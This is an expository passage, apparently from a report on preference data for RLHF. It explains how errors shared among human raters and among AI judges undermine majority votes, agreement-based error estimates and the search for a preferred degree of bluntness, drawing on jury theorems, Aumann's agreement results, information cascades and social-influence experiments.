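| 1,000 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.101 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.100 |

Adding raters reduces only e. Adding questions also reduces u, which is why 25 raters with ten questions do better than 1,000 raters with one. Neither reduces b, and the correlation between raters' estimates doesn't reveal it, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged.

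### What correlation does to a majority

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given in *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), an odd number of people vote independently between two options, and each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If raters have an error rate of 0.3, a single rater is right 70% of the time, the majority among five raters is right 84% of the time, and the majority among 25 is right about 98% of the time.

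A common way to model dependence between raters is to imagine an opinion leader, such as a trainer whose advice raters remember. Each rater copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the raters, the correlation between two raters' votes is π². A correlation of 0.2 therefore means that each rater copies the leader about 45% of the time.

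With an error rate of 0.3, each rater is then right 83% of the time when the leader is right, but only 39% of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority of a very large group almost always matches the leader, so it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater. Smaller groups do slightly better, with the majority right about 77% of the time for seven raters and 74% for 25. If the correlation is below about 0.08, each rater is more likely to be right than wrong even when the leader is wrong, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, as in Condorcet's theorem.

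*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews conditions that Krishna Ladha derived in 1992, under which the majority beats the average voter despite correlated votes. The conditions depend on the voters' average accuracy and how correlated their votes are overall. If each voter errs with probability p and any two voters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the share who are right approaches ρp(1 − p) as the group grows. When ρ is small and p is well below one half, that share stays close to 1 − p, safely above one half. The paper also describes later results in which large groups remain reliable because the average covariance shrinks as they grow, for example when each person's errors correlate only with those of a few neighbours.

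Raters can also depend on the same evidence without copying anyone. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in courtrooms and many expert panels, because jurors respond to a shared body of evidence and have no separate access to the truth. Dietrich and List prove that the probability of a correct majority then converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose that raters judge replies from one summary of patient interviews, which points to the wrong reply 10% of the time, and that each rater reads the summary correctly 80% of the time. A single rater is right 74% of the time and a majority of 25 about 90%, but no larger group can do better. If both replies were equally likely to be correct beforehand, even a unanimous vote of a thousand raters cannot push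 the odds above nine to one. (The section "Deciding what raters may know and tell one another" discusses how much information raters should share.)

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or wrong, and that correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more common. Five independent raters with an error rate of 0.3 are all wrong 0.24% of the time, and a unanimous vote gives odds of 69 to 1 that they are right. With the opinion leader and a correlation of 0.2, all five are wrong 2.6% of the time, and the odds fall to about 11 to 1.

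Shared errors also spoil the method from "Choosing a model of rater error" that estimates error rates from agreement. For two raters with the same error rate p, the equation becomes

2A − 1 = (1 − 2p)² + 4ρp(1 − p),

where A is the share of questions on which they agree. If p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, they agree 66.4% of the time. A developer who assumes independence would infer an error rate of 0.21 and plan for about half as many answers as the true rate requires. If the raters always made the same mistakes, they would seem perfect.

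### Why one correlation is not enough

Raters' error rate and the correlation between two raters' errors are not enough to calculate how often the majority is right, even with three raters. In both columns of the table, each rater is wrong 30% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.2.

| Outcome | Errors occur singly or all together | Errors occur mostly in pairs |
|---|---|---|
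| All three right | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| One wrong | 50.4% | 10.8% |
| Two wrong | 0% | 39.6% |
| All three wrong | 13.2% | 0% |
| Majority right | 86.8% | 60.4% |

Three independent raters would produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. The positively correlated raters in the middle column do better, because most of their errors are made by one rater while the other two are correct and outvote it. Those in the last column do worse than a single rater.

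Kaniovski (2008) calculates the highest and lowest majority accuracy compatible with a given error rate and pattern of dependence. He also proves two theorems that fill in the missing information differently. In one, positive correlation makes the majority less accurate, and adding raters can lower accuracy up to a certain group size and raise it beyond that. In the other, correlation has no effect on the majority. With the opinion leader, adding raters raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. A developer therefore needs to know how many raters tend to fail together. The effective number of raters describes the precision of an average and does not predict how often a vote will be right.

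### A search that settles on the wrong value

Suppose θ is 0.40, but every rater answers as though it were 0.50, perhaps because the blunter replies also happen to be better written. The raters make no other mistakes, and the developer uses ordinary halving. At the first midpoint the raters are indifferent, and we suppose they choose the softer reply.

| Query | Midpoint | Choice | Correct for θ = 0.40? | Range left |
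|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | softer | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | blunter | yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | blunter | yes | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | blunter | no | 0.4375 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.46875 | blunter | no | 0.46875 to 0.5 |

Every later answer is wrong too. After ten questions the range is 0.499 to 0.5, so the search appears to have located θ to within 1/1,024 of the scale, but its error is about a hundred times that. If the raters had chosen the blunter reply at the start, that answer would have excluded θ, and the search would have approached 0.5 from above.

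The bias makes answers wrong only for midpoints between 0.40 and 0.50. On a fixed list of 1,023 evenly spaced midpoints, about a tenth of the answers would be wrong. In this search, seven of the ten answers are wrong because most of its questions fall in that region. The fixed list would still lead to the same wrong value, since the raters' choices change sides at 0.50 either way.

Shared errors can also mislead a method that never discards any part of the scale. Suppose the raters follow the logistic model with slope 10, but centred on 0.50 rather than the true value. After 100 answers near 0.50, the standard error is about 0.02, and a typical 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.54. After 1,000 answers, it runs from about 0.49 to 0.51. If 100 answers at a midpoint of 0.5 split evenly, they favour θ = 0.50 over θ = 0.40 by about 160,000 to 1. The answers give no sign of the error, because the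 model predicts an even split at an indifference point.

### Searching when errors depend on earlier errors

Some kinds of dependence are much less harmful. Xu (2026), in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*, proves that a search can still succeed if the sequence of errors stays sufficiently unpredictable. Suppose that the first t answers contain w errors in particular places. For every such sequence, of any length, the theorem requires that its probability be at most

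D × [(1 − p)^(t−w) × p^w]^s.

The expression in square brackets is the probability of the sequence if errors were independent with rate p, where p is below one half. The constant D, which is at least 1, allows a fixed amount of slack. The exponent s lies between 0 and 1. If D and s are both 1, the errors must be independent. A smaller s allows more dependence.

The limit applies to the sequence as a whole, so it does not guarantee anything about the next answer. Given the earlier answers, an error may be certain if those answers were unpredictable enough to compensate. Errors can therefore come in runs, and a run can start when errors do the most harm.

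The search uses verified backtracking, a method that Feige and colleagues introduced for independent errors in 1994. On the bluntness scale it works like this:

1. Ask whether θ is above the lower end of the current range and whether it is below the upper end.
2. Ask which half of the range contains θ.
3. Repeat each of these questions a fixed number of times and use the majority answer.
4. If either check in step 1 fails, go back to the previous, larger range. Otherwise move to the chosen half.
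5. When the range is a single step, keep checking it. Each success moves a counter forward and each failure moves it back, and the search stops when the counter reaches its target.

The search can therefore undo a wrong turn. If θ is 0.62 and the search has moved to the range from 0 to 0.5, the check at the upper end should soon fail. The target in step 5 rises as the search goes deeper, which keeps the total probability of a wrong result below the chosen limit.

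The cost depends on

K = h + ln D + ln(1/η) + 1,

where h is the number of halvings needed to reach the right step and η is the acceptable probability of a wrong result. Xu shows that the method works whenever s is at or above a threshold s_c. At the threshold, the average number of answers is at most proportional to K³. Above it, the number is also at most proportional to K/(s − s_c). Doubling K thus multiplies the cubic bound by eight and the linear one by two. Xu proves that a cubic delay can really occur in a related search for solutions to logical formulas. For the noisy search, the cubic result is only an upper limit, and the threshold may be higher than necessary.

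In practice the condition leaves little room for dependence. Working through Xu's formulas gives a threshold of about 0.92 for an error rate of 0.1 and about 0.998 for an error rate of 0.3. At those thresholds, one completely predictable error has to be balanced by an average of about 86 independent answers in the first case and about 1,200 in the second. The method also needs many answers. With 1,024 steps, D = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, it needs at least 96 when p = 0.1 and 705 when p = 0.3, even if no check fails. For independent errors, the corresponding upper limits on the average number of answers were 37 and 151 ("Working out how many noisy answers are needed").

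If raters share a constant bias, no fixed value of D satisfies the condition. In the halving example, the raters give three correct answers and then only errors, with probability 1. If errors were independent with p = 0.3, the first ten of these answers would have a probability of about 0.000075, so D would have to be about 13,000. Each further error multiplies the required D by more than three. The condition still fails if the biased raters also err independently at a rate of 0.3, because each answer between 0.40 and 0.50 is then wrong with probability 0.7, and long runs of errors are still far too likely. Backtracking wouldn't help either, because raters who answer as though θ were 0.50 reject every range that excludes 0.50 and lead the search back there.

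(Perfect raters break the condition too, since a long run of correct answers is then certain. The search would of course succeed with them. The condition is enough to guarantee success, but not necessary for it.)

### How many independent opinions AI judges provide

AI judges are the easiest raters to test for shared errors, because a developer can ask them all the same questions. The table gives the results of two studies that did this.

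| Panel | Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven model families | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine | Which of two replies is better | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompt styles each | Which of two replies is better | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Which of two replies is better | 0.56 | 1.4 |
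| Six frontier and five open-weight models | Which of two replies is better | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The first two rows come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). For the first row, the judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The panel's majority was correct 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

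Difficulty explains little of this. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions that had divided people to a similar degree, the mean correlation fell to 0.06. Changing the wording or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.9. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent judges. The overlap therefore doesn't come only from questions that divide people, which may have no single right answer and where a shared "error" could be a reasonable reading. Shared errors can also mislead methods that learn from agreement. On this panel, Dawid and Skene's model, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%.

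Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran the experiments in the other three rows. Their ten main judges answered 1,133 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench 2, and the mean correlation of 0.21 gives an effective number of 3.5. On two other sets of preference data, the effective numbers for the same ten judges were 3.4 and 2.9. The three frontier models, all from different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on a subset of 400 pairs, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The more accurate judges made fewer errors, but a larger proportion of their errors was shared.

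Panels with a higher effective number of judges were not always more accurate. On those 400 pairs, the mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8 and its majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models had an effective number of 1.4 and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also simulated errors concentrated in a small group of judges. In that case, the average correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable, as we would expect from the example with three raters.

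Ignoring the correlation can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of replies to another, using a sample of 100 pairs each time. For one category of question, they found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair of replies as one observation. For mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

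Both studies depend on their answer keys. Kohli used the original RewardBench because language models had supplied some of the labels in its successor, and judges from the same model families might share those models' mistakes. Hossain and colleagues used the successor. They found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation, but random changes don't reproduce mistakes that the judges and the answer key share.

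### What is known about human raters

These figures don't measure the correlation between people. In Kohli's human comparison, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli drew ten labels per question at random from the pooled answers, without tracking who gave them, so the comparison can't detect errors shared by colleagues or by people with the same training. The human majority also served as the answer key, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct.

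Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that nobody has directly measured the correlation within groups of RLHF raters. A developer therefore has to plan for a range of values. A hundred raters provide about as much information as 50 independent raters if the correlation is 0.01, 17 if it is 0.05 and five if it is 0.2.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also hypothesize a specific source of shared bias. Raters who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and put off practical advice. This would move their answers towards the soft end of the bluntness scale. The shift would not reflect a lasting difference in values, because the same person would answer differently under better conditions.

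In their example, whose inputs are all illustrative, 20% of the answers come from raters in such a state, which raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by 0.15. The overall probability then rises by 0.03, say from 0.50 to 0.53. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, increasing the correlation within clusters from 0 to 0.2 cuts the effective number of raters from 1,000 to about 25 but leaves the rise at 0.03. A reward model that fits the new probability exactly would give the comforting reply an extra 0.12 in log-odds. With a slope of 10, that is a shift of only 0.012 on the bluntness scale, but training can amplify it. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. If the penalty has weight 0.1, the odds of producing the comforting reply would rise by a factor of about 3.3 at the theoretical optimum.

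The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare replies. Their most direct prediction is that raters' liking for comforting replies grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only companies with records of individual raters could check this, and to interpret a positive result they would need to separate the effect of exposure from that of changes in the tasks. It would count against the hypothesis if preferences stayed stable over time after allowing for the topic, the model and the instructions.

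Outsiders can study only the finished models. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information and borderline safety cases. It measures features such as how early replies offer comfort and how often they move on to advice. If raters' stress influenced the models, it should have made them more comforting mainly on the distressing prompts, whereas general training for warmth should affect replies to all prompts about equally. But companies may also train models to be especially comforting in a crisis, so this pattern alone would not show that the raters' stress was the cause.

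The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the middle stage, so a positive result there could not show that stressed human raters had caused it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions. These would test the hypothesis directly but would need ethical review. "Detecting shared bias and deciding when to stop" describes checks that a developer can run without knowing what caused a bias.

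## Deciding what raters may know and tell one another

Developers themselves create much of the dependence between raters. They write guidelines, brief raters on the task, display an AI model's suggested answer beside each pair, and sometimes let raters discuss hard cases. Each of these gives raters something in common, which may be the information they need or an error.

### A briefing and a private signal

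Suppose that each rater forms a view of θ from two signals. One is a common signal c, such as the degree of bluntness that a briefing recommends. The other is a private signal s_i from the rater's own experience, with an error that is independent of everyone else's and zero on average. If rater i puts weight w on the briefing, the rater answers as though θ were

x_i = w·c + (1 − w)·s_i.

Suppose θ is 0.40 and the briefing points to 0.50. If raters give equal weight to the briefing and their private signals, the average view of a large group approaches 0.45, whereas the average of the private signals alone would approach 0.40. Asking more raters cancels the private errors but leaves half of the briefing's error.

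The weight w that raters give the briefing also determines how much they agree. If their private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, their views have a standard deviation of 0.1 × (1 − w), whether the briefing is right or wrong. The table shows the effect on a query with its midpoint at 0.43, for which the softer reply is correct.

| Weight on the briefing | Standard deviation of raters' views | Correct answers if the briefing points to 0.40 | Correct answers if it points to 0.50 |
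|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 66% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 73% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 88% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 99.9% | almost 0% |

In the last row, raters are almost unanimous under either briefing. If agreement rises after a developer rewrites a guideline, the developer learns that raters are following it, but they would also follow it if it were wrong.

Equal weights can be perfectly sensible for each rater. If briefings typically err by 0.1, as private signals do, a rater who has to answer alone can do no better than split the difference. But the developer has many raters and only one briefing. With 25 raters, the best estimate gives the briefing the same weight as each private signal, 1/26, and has a typical error of about 0.02. The average of the raters' views has a typical error of 0.051, because the briefing makes up half of every view. (These raters'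 errors have a correlation of 0.5, so no number of them is worth more than two independent ones.)

A developer who knew w could remove the briefing's influence afterwards. Here, (0.45 − 0.5 × 0.50)/0.5 gives back 0.40. To measure w, the developer could randomly give half the raters a different briefing. If raters whose briefing points to 0.30 average 0.35, and the others average 0.45, then changing the briefing by 0.20 moved the answers by 0.10, so w is 0.5. The two briefings could be defensible guidelines that lean in different directions, so nobody would have to mislead the raters.

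### An AI suggestion that helps each rater and hurts the majority

Suppose raters working alone are right 70% of the time, and an AI suggestion is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. Each rater adopts the suggestion on a random half of the queries and ignores it on the rest.

| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 70% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 70.5% |
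| The majority of 25 is right | 98% | 81% |

The suggestion makes each rater more accurate and increases agreement, but it makes the majority much less accurate. The majority usually follows the suggestion even when it is wrong, as with the opinion leader in "Allowing for errors that raters share". A developer who checked only individual accuracy and agreement would therefore keep the suggestion.

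The developer could get the benefit without the harm by collecting the raters' answers first and then counting the AI as one more voter. If votes are weighted by their log odds of being correct, an AI judge that is right 80% of the time should get about 1.6 times the weight of one of these raters. Showing the suggestion makes more sense when only one rater will answer each query, because the result then depends on that rater's accuracy alone. The calculation also depends on the raters' own errors being independent. If the raters already share a bias that the AI lacks, seeing its suggestions may correct that bias.

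### The case for letting raters talk

There is a respectable argument that people who tell one another their opinions should end up agreeing, and that their agreement is then justified. It starts from Aumann's (1976) proof, in *Agreeing to Disagree*, that if two people begin with the same prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people's probabilities become common knowledge when they tell each other what they are and trust each other.

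To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that rater 1 gives the event probability q1 and rater 2 gives it probability q2. Rater 1 may have seen any of several things in private that are consistent with public knowledge, but would give q1 in every case. The average over these cases, which is the probability of the event given public knowledge alone, is therefore also q1. By the same argument for rater 2, this probability is q2. Since the raters have the same prior and the same public knowledge, q1 and q2 must be equal.

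Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One person has seen it land heads once and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other has seen one tail and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Econlib (2015) quotes Cowen and Hanson making the same point, that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

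Under Aumann's theorem, two people with a common prior must agree once their opinions are common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, show how they can reach that agreement. If each person's information can take only finitely many forms, stating probabilities back and forth and revising them leads to agreement in a finite number of steps. For any number n, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. Each repetition is informative because it rules out some of what the speaker might have seen.

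The agreement isn't always the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. A LessWrong post about the paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Whatever they rolled, each gives a probability of 1/6, so they already agree and learn nothing from exchanging probabilities. If Alice instead told Bob what she rolled, he would know whether the numbers matched.

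Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. With slightly loaded dice, Alice's exact probability would depend on her number and so reveal it. But in the post's example, moving from one number to the next changes the probability by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. People don't report beliefs that finely, and a rater who clicks on one of two replies reveals at most one bit. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance when raters see only one another's choices.

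Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask whether people can reach the truth through much simpler behaviour. In their model, each person's starting view is the true value plus an independent error that averages zero. People then repeatedly replace their view with a weighted average of the views they hear. If everyone is connected, at least indirectly, the views generally converge to a weighted average of the starting views, where each person's weight is their influence. Golub and Jackson prove that, as the group grows, this consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence shrinks towards zero.

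A person can be too influential even if everyone else gives them little weight. If every rater gives 10% of the weight to a trainer and spreads the rest over all the raters, while the trainer gives 10% to the raters and 90% to the trainer's own view, the trainer's influence is one half, however many raters there are. If the trainer starts at 0.50 and the raters average 0.40, everyone ends up at 0.45, as with the briefing. If the trainer instead gave the raters half of the weight, the trainer's influence would fall to one sixth and the consensus would be 0.417. Golub and Jackson find that how quickly a group reaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is right, so speed doesn't help distinguish good networks from bad ones.

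### Whether raters meet the conditions

Human raters fall short of these conditions in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

**Common priors.** Raters who share all their evidence can still disagree if they started with different priors. Suppose two raters consider whether most patients would choose the blunter reply. One starts at 20% and the other at 80%, and both read evidence that favours "yes" by four to one. They move to 50% and 94%, and have no further reason to converge. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people differ only because their information differs. He concedes that people who respect each other often disagree heartily, which might count against this view, but adds that they may also suspect each other of systematic bias. Raters from different cultures or professions plausibly have different priors and suspect each other of bias.

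A rater's stated opinion summarises what they know only if it is sincere. Coyne's comparison of annotation practices shows that some developers have selected raters for agreeing with the researchers. A rater who knows this has a reason to give the expected answer, and other raters who hear that answer learn about the selection rule instead of the patients. Paying raters for matching the majority would create the same incentive.

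You can't tell whether raters are reasoning well by listening to their discussion. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that almost any finite exchange of opinions could come from two perfectly rational people. In one of their examples, the two agree on a probability of 1/4 for several rounds and then move to 3/4 together. The only exceptions are exchanges in which someone claims complete certainty and the next opinion differs.

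Aumann's theorem is about the probability of a single event, such as "most patients would choose the blunter reply". "I would choose the blunter reply" is a different event for every rater. A rater with θ = 0.3 and another with θ = 0.8 can agree about how patients react to bad news and still want different things for themselves. Aumann makes a related distinction when he writes that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an exchange of information, but not if people have "innate" differences in their priors. So the theorem could at most justify a consensus about the population's centre or about informed judgement. If discussion brings two raters' own preferences closer together, either they have learned something relevant to those preferences or one of them has given way.

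**Independent starting views.** Golub and Jackson's result holds only if private errors cancel out, so it doesn't apply to a group whose members have all read the same mistaken briefing. Their views already average 0.45 before anyone speaks, and even a perfectly balanced network will converge to 0.45. Some raters may also start with no view. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) finds that when some members start out uninformed, a network that would otherwise combine everyone's signals well may reflect only a fraction of them. The final opinion gives extra weight to informed people who have many uninformed, well-connected people around them.

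*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) finds that when θ changes over time, independent private signals are not enough for people to learn well from their neighbours. The signals also need sufficiently different distributions. This suggests that a developer tracking a changing value should recruit raters with different kinds of experience.

### How two early answers can decide the rest

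Raters who see earlier answers may stop using their own information. In the usual illustration, an urn holds either two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red, with equal probability. *Information Cascades Revisited* (The Noisy Channel, 2012) describes people taking turns to draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority.

The same reasoning applies to raters who judge which of two replies most patients would prefer. Suppose most patients would prefer the softer reply. Each rater sees all earlier choices and has a private impression that is right two times in three. If a rater's evidence is evenly balanced, the rater follows their private impression.

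| Rater | Private impression | Odds for the blunter reply from earlier choices | Odds after adding the private impression | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blunter | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | blunter |
| 2 | blunter | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | blunter |
| 3 | softer | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | blunter |
| 4 | softer | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | blunter |
| 5 | softer | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | blunter |

Rater 3 would have chosen the blunter reply whichever impression they had, so rater 4 learns nothing from that choice. Rater 4 is therefore in the same position as rater 3, and so is everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade. These raters all choose the blunter reply, even though most of them privately lean towards the correct one.

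A cascade starts as soon as one reply leads by two. Under these assumptions, it settles on the correct reply 80% of the time, however many raters follow. If 25 raters answered without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. A developer who saw 25 identical answers and assumed they were independent would calculate odds of more than 33 million to one that the answer was correct, but if the raters had seen one another's answers, the odds would be four to one.

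A long cascade is fragile because it rests on so little evidence. A rater known to be right 90% of the time would rationally break it after a contrary impression, since that impression's odds of nine to one outweigh the cascade's four to one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of this research, lists both the fragility of mass behaviour and the complete blockage of learning among its themes.

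This problem arises because raters see only one another's choices. If they announced their probabilities instead, rater 3 would report 67% for the blunter reply after a contrary impression and 89% after a supporting one, so everyone could tell which impression rater 3 had. This is a reason to record each rater's confidence, although doing so helps only if raters can judge their own confidence reasonably well.

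In experiments, people follow the crowd less consistently than the theory predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people for correct guesses in the urn game. Cascades formed in most periods where the early choices were lopsided enough to justify one. However, Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people in cascades reason as the theory assumes and found little support for it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. People who follow that rule keep revealing what they know, so a complete cascade may be uncommon among raters. Neither experiment involved values, and a rater asked for a personal preference has less reason to treat other people's choices as evidence.

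### Counting the same evidence twice

Even raters who never ignore their own evidence can give too much weight to the information they have in common. In the model with the briefing, each rater's view is half briefing and half private signal. If raters share their views and take the average, the result combines their private signals, but the briefing still makes up half of it. If they share their private signals instead, they can count the briefing only once.

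| Raters | Expected result from averaging views | Expected result from pooling signals and counting the briefing once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.433 |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.410 |
| 25 | 0.450 | 0.404 |

Ideal reasoners could recover each other's private signals from the views they state. Someone who hears 0.47, and knows that the speaker gave equal weight to a briefing at 0.50 and a private signal, can work out that the signal was 0.44. Aumann's theorem relies on this kind of inference, which requires everyone to know what everyone else has read and how much weight they gave it. According to Golub and Jackson, in experiments with networks of only three people, participants updated fairly well in some situations but did poorly at evaluating repeated observations and indirect information of uncertain origin.

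Double counting also makes people overconfident. If a shared briefing and each rater's private signal both have a typical error of 0.1, nine raters who treat their views as independent will expect their average to be off by about 0.024, but its typical error is 0.053.

How much a second opinion should move someone depends on where it came from. The LessWrong post *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, by nine to one in either case, and is tossed twice. Two people each see one of the tosses, but don't know whether they saw the same one. Both saw heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. If they saw different tosses, they should now be almost 99% sure, and if they saw the same toss they should stay at 90%. Since they can't tell, the right answer is about 94%. Two raters who agree after reading the same briefing are in this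 position, and so is a developer who doesn't know what they read. (The next section, "Detecting shared bias and deciding when to stop", covers corrections that use raters' predictions of one another's answers.)

### What happens when people see one another's estimates

The experiments mostly use estimation tasks with a known answer, so researchers can check whether accuracy rises with agreement. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that agreement can rise without accuracy improving. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) summarises their result as showing that people's estimates become more positively correlated when they can see other people's, and that the crowd can perform worse.

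Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, studied the best-known bias in such tasks, the tendency to underestimate large quantities. They put 216 students in 18 groups of 12 and asked each student 36 questions. For each question, the students gave an estimate, saw between one and eleven estimates from their group, and then estimated again. The second estimates were less spread out in all 18 conditions and closer to the truth on average. But earlier work had found that when people see one randomly chosen estimate, this gain in accuracy comes from outliers moving towards the centre of the group. The centre itself, which is what a developer would use, doesn't get more accurate.

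The researchers also tried choosing which estimates to show. They knew from earlier data that the logarithm of the median estimate is about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. If the true value is one million, for example, the median is near 250,000. They therefore corrected the median upward and showed some participants the estimates closest to the corrected value. This countered the bias and improved the group's accuracy more than showing random estimates or those closest to the median. The method works only when the direction and size of the bias are known in advance. A developer who wants to learn a value seldom knows either, and without that knowledge, choosing which answers raters see would only steer them.

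People seem to follow a summary of others' answers more than the answers themselves. In a second experiment, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, again tested 216 people in groups of 12, this time with 42 questions. Some saw individual estimates, and others saw only the average and the number of estimates it was based on. Accuracy improved by similar amounts either way, but people followed the average more, and the more estimates it was based on, the more they followed it. If this carries over to annotation, a display such as "82% of raters chose the softer reply" would make raters conform more than a list of individual answers would, without making them any more accurate.

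The most detailed evidence on shared errors comes from Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. They assigned 600 people to groups of four, who estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. The true value was between 50 and 250, with no named unit, and stayed the same throughout. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be. From the second round on, they also saw the other members' previous estimates. In the first condition, they saw the exact estimates. In the second, each reader saw a separately distorted version, off by up to five units. In the third, each estimate was distorted before it was posted, so all three readers saw the same wrong number.

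| How estimates reached other members | Share of rounds clustered around a wrong value | Weight on others' estimates | Average bias in rounds 20–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 16.2% | 0.27 | −12.4 |
| With a separate distortion for each reader | 10.0% | 0.51 | −9.2 |
| With one distortion for all readers | 21.7% | 0.50 | −10.5 |

A round counted as clustered around a wrong value if the four estimates were, on average, within five units of their mean and that mean was at least five units from the truth. The difference between the two kinds of distortion was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the difference between shared distortion and exact estimates was not (p = 0.278), so the experiment doesn't establish that posting errors is worse than posting accurate estimates.

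Shared errors did more harm because there were fewer independent errors to cancel out. People gave others' estimates about the same weight under both kinds of distortion, so weighting does not explain the difference. In each round, four members each read three estimates, which makes twelve readings. Separate distortions produce twelve errors that partly cancel, while shared distortions produce only four, each read three times, so the variance of their average is three times as large. A wrong answer in a worked example that every rater reads is a shared error, whereas misreadings of a correct example are usually separate errors.

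Participants also shared an error before they saw one another's estimates. They guessed too low in the first round, perhaps because high readings seemed implausible for a room. The group's average starting error predicted a member's later error much better than that member's own starting error (coefficients of 0.59 and 0.16). After more than twenty rounds of exchange, with an accurate thermometer in view the whole time, the average estimate in every condition was still about ten units too low. Since every group exchanged estimates, the experiment can't show whether people working alone would have done better.

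In a parallel experiment, GPT agents reported less confidence when the channel was noisy, but shared distortions didn't harm them in the way they harmed people. AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how social information affects human raters, even though they share errors for other reasons.

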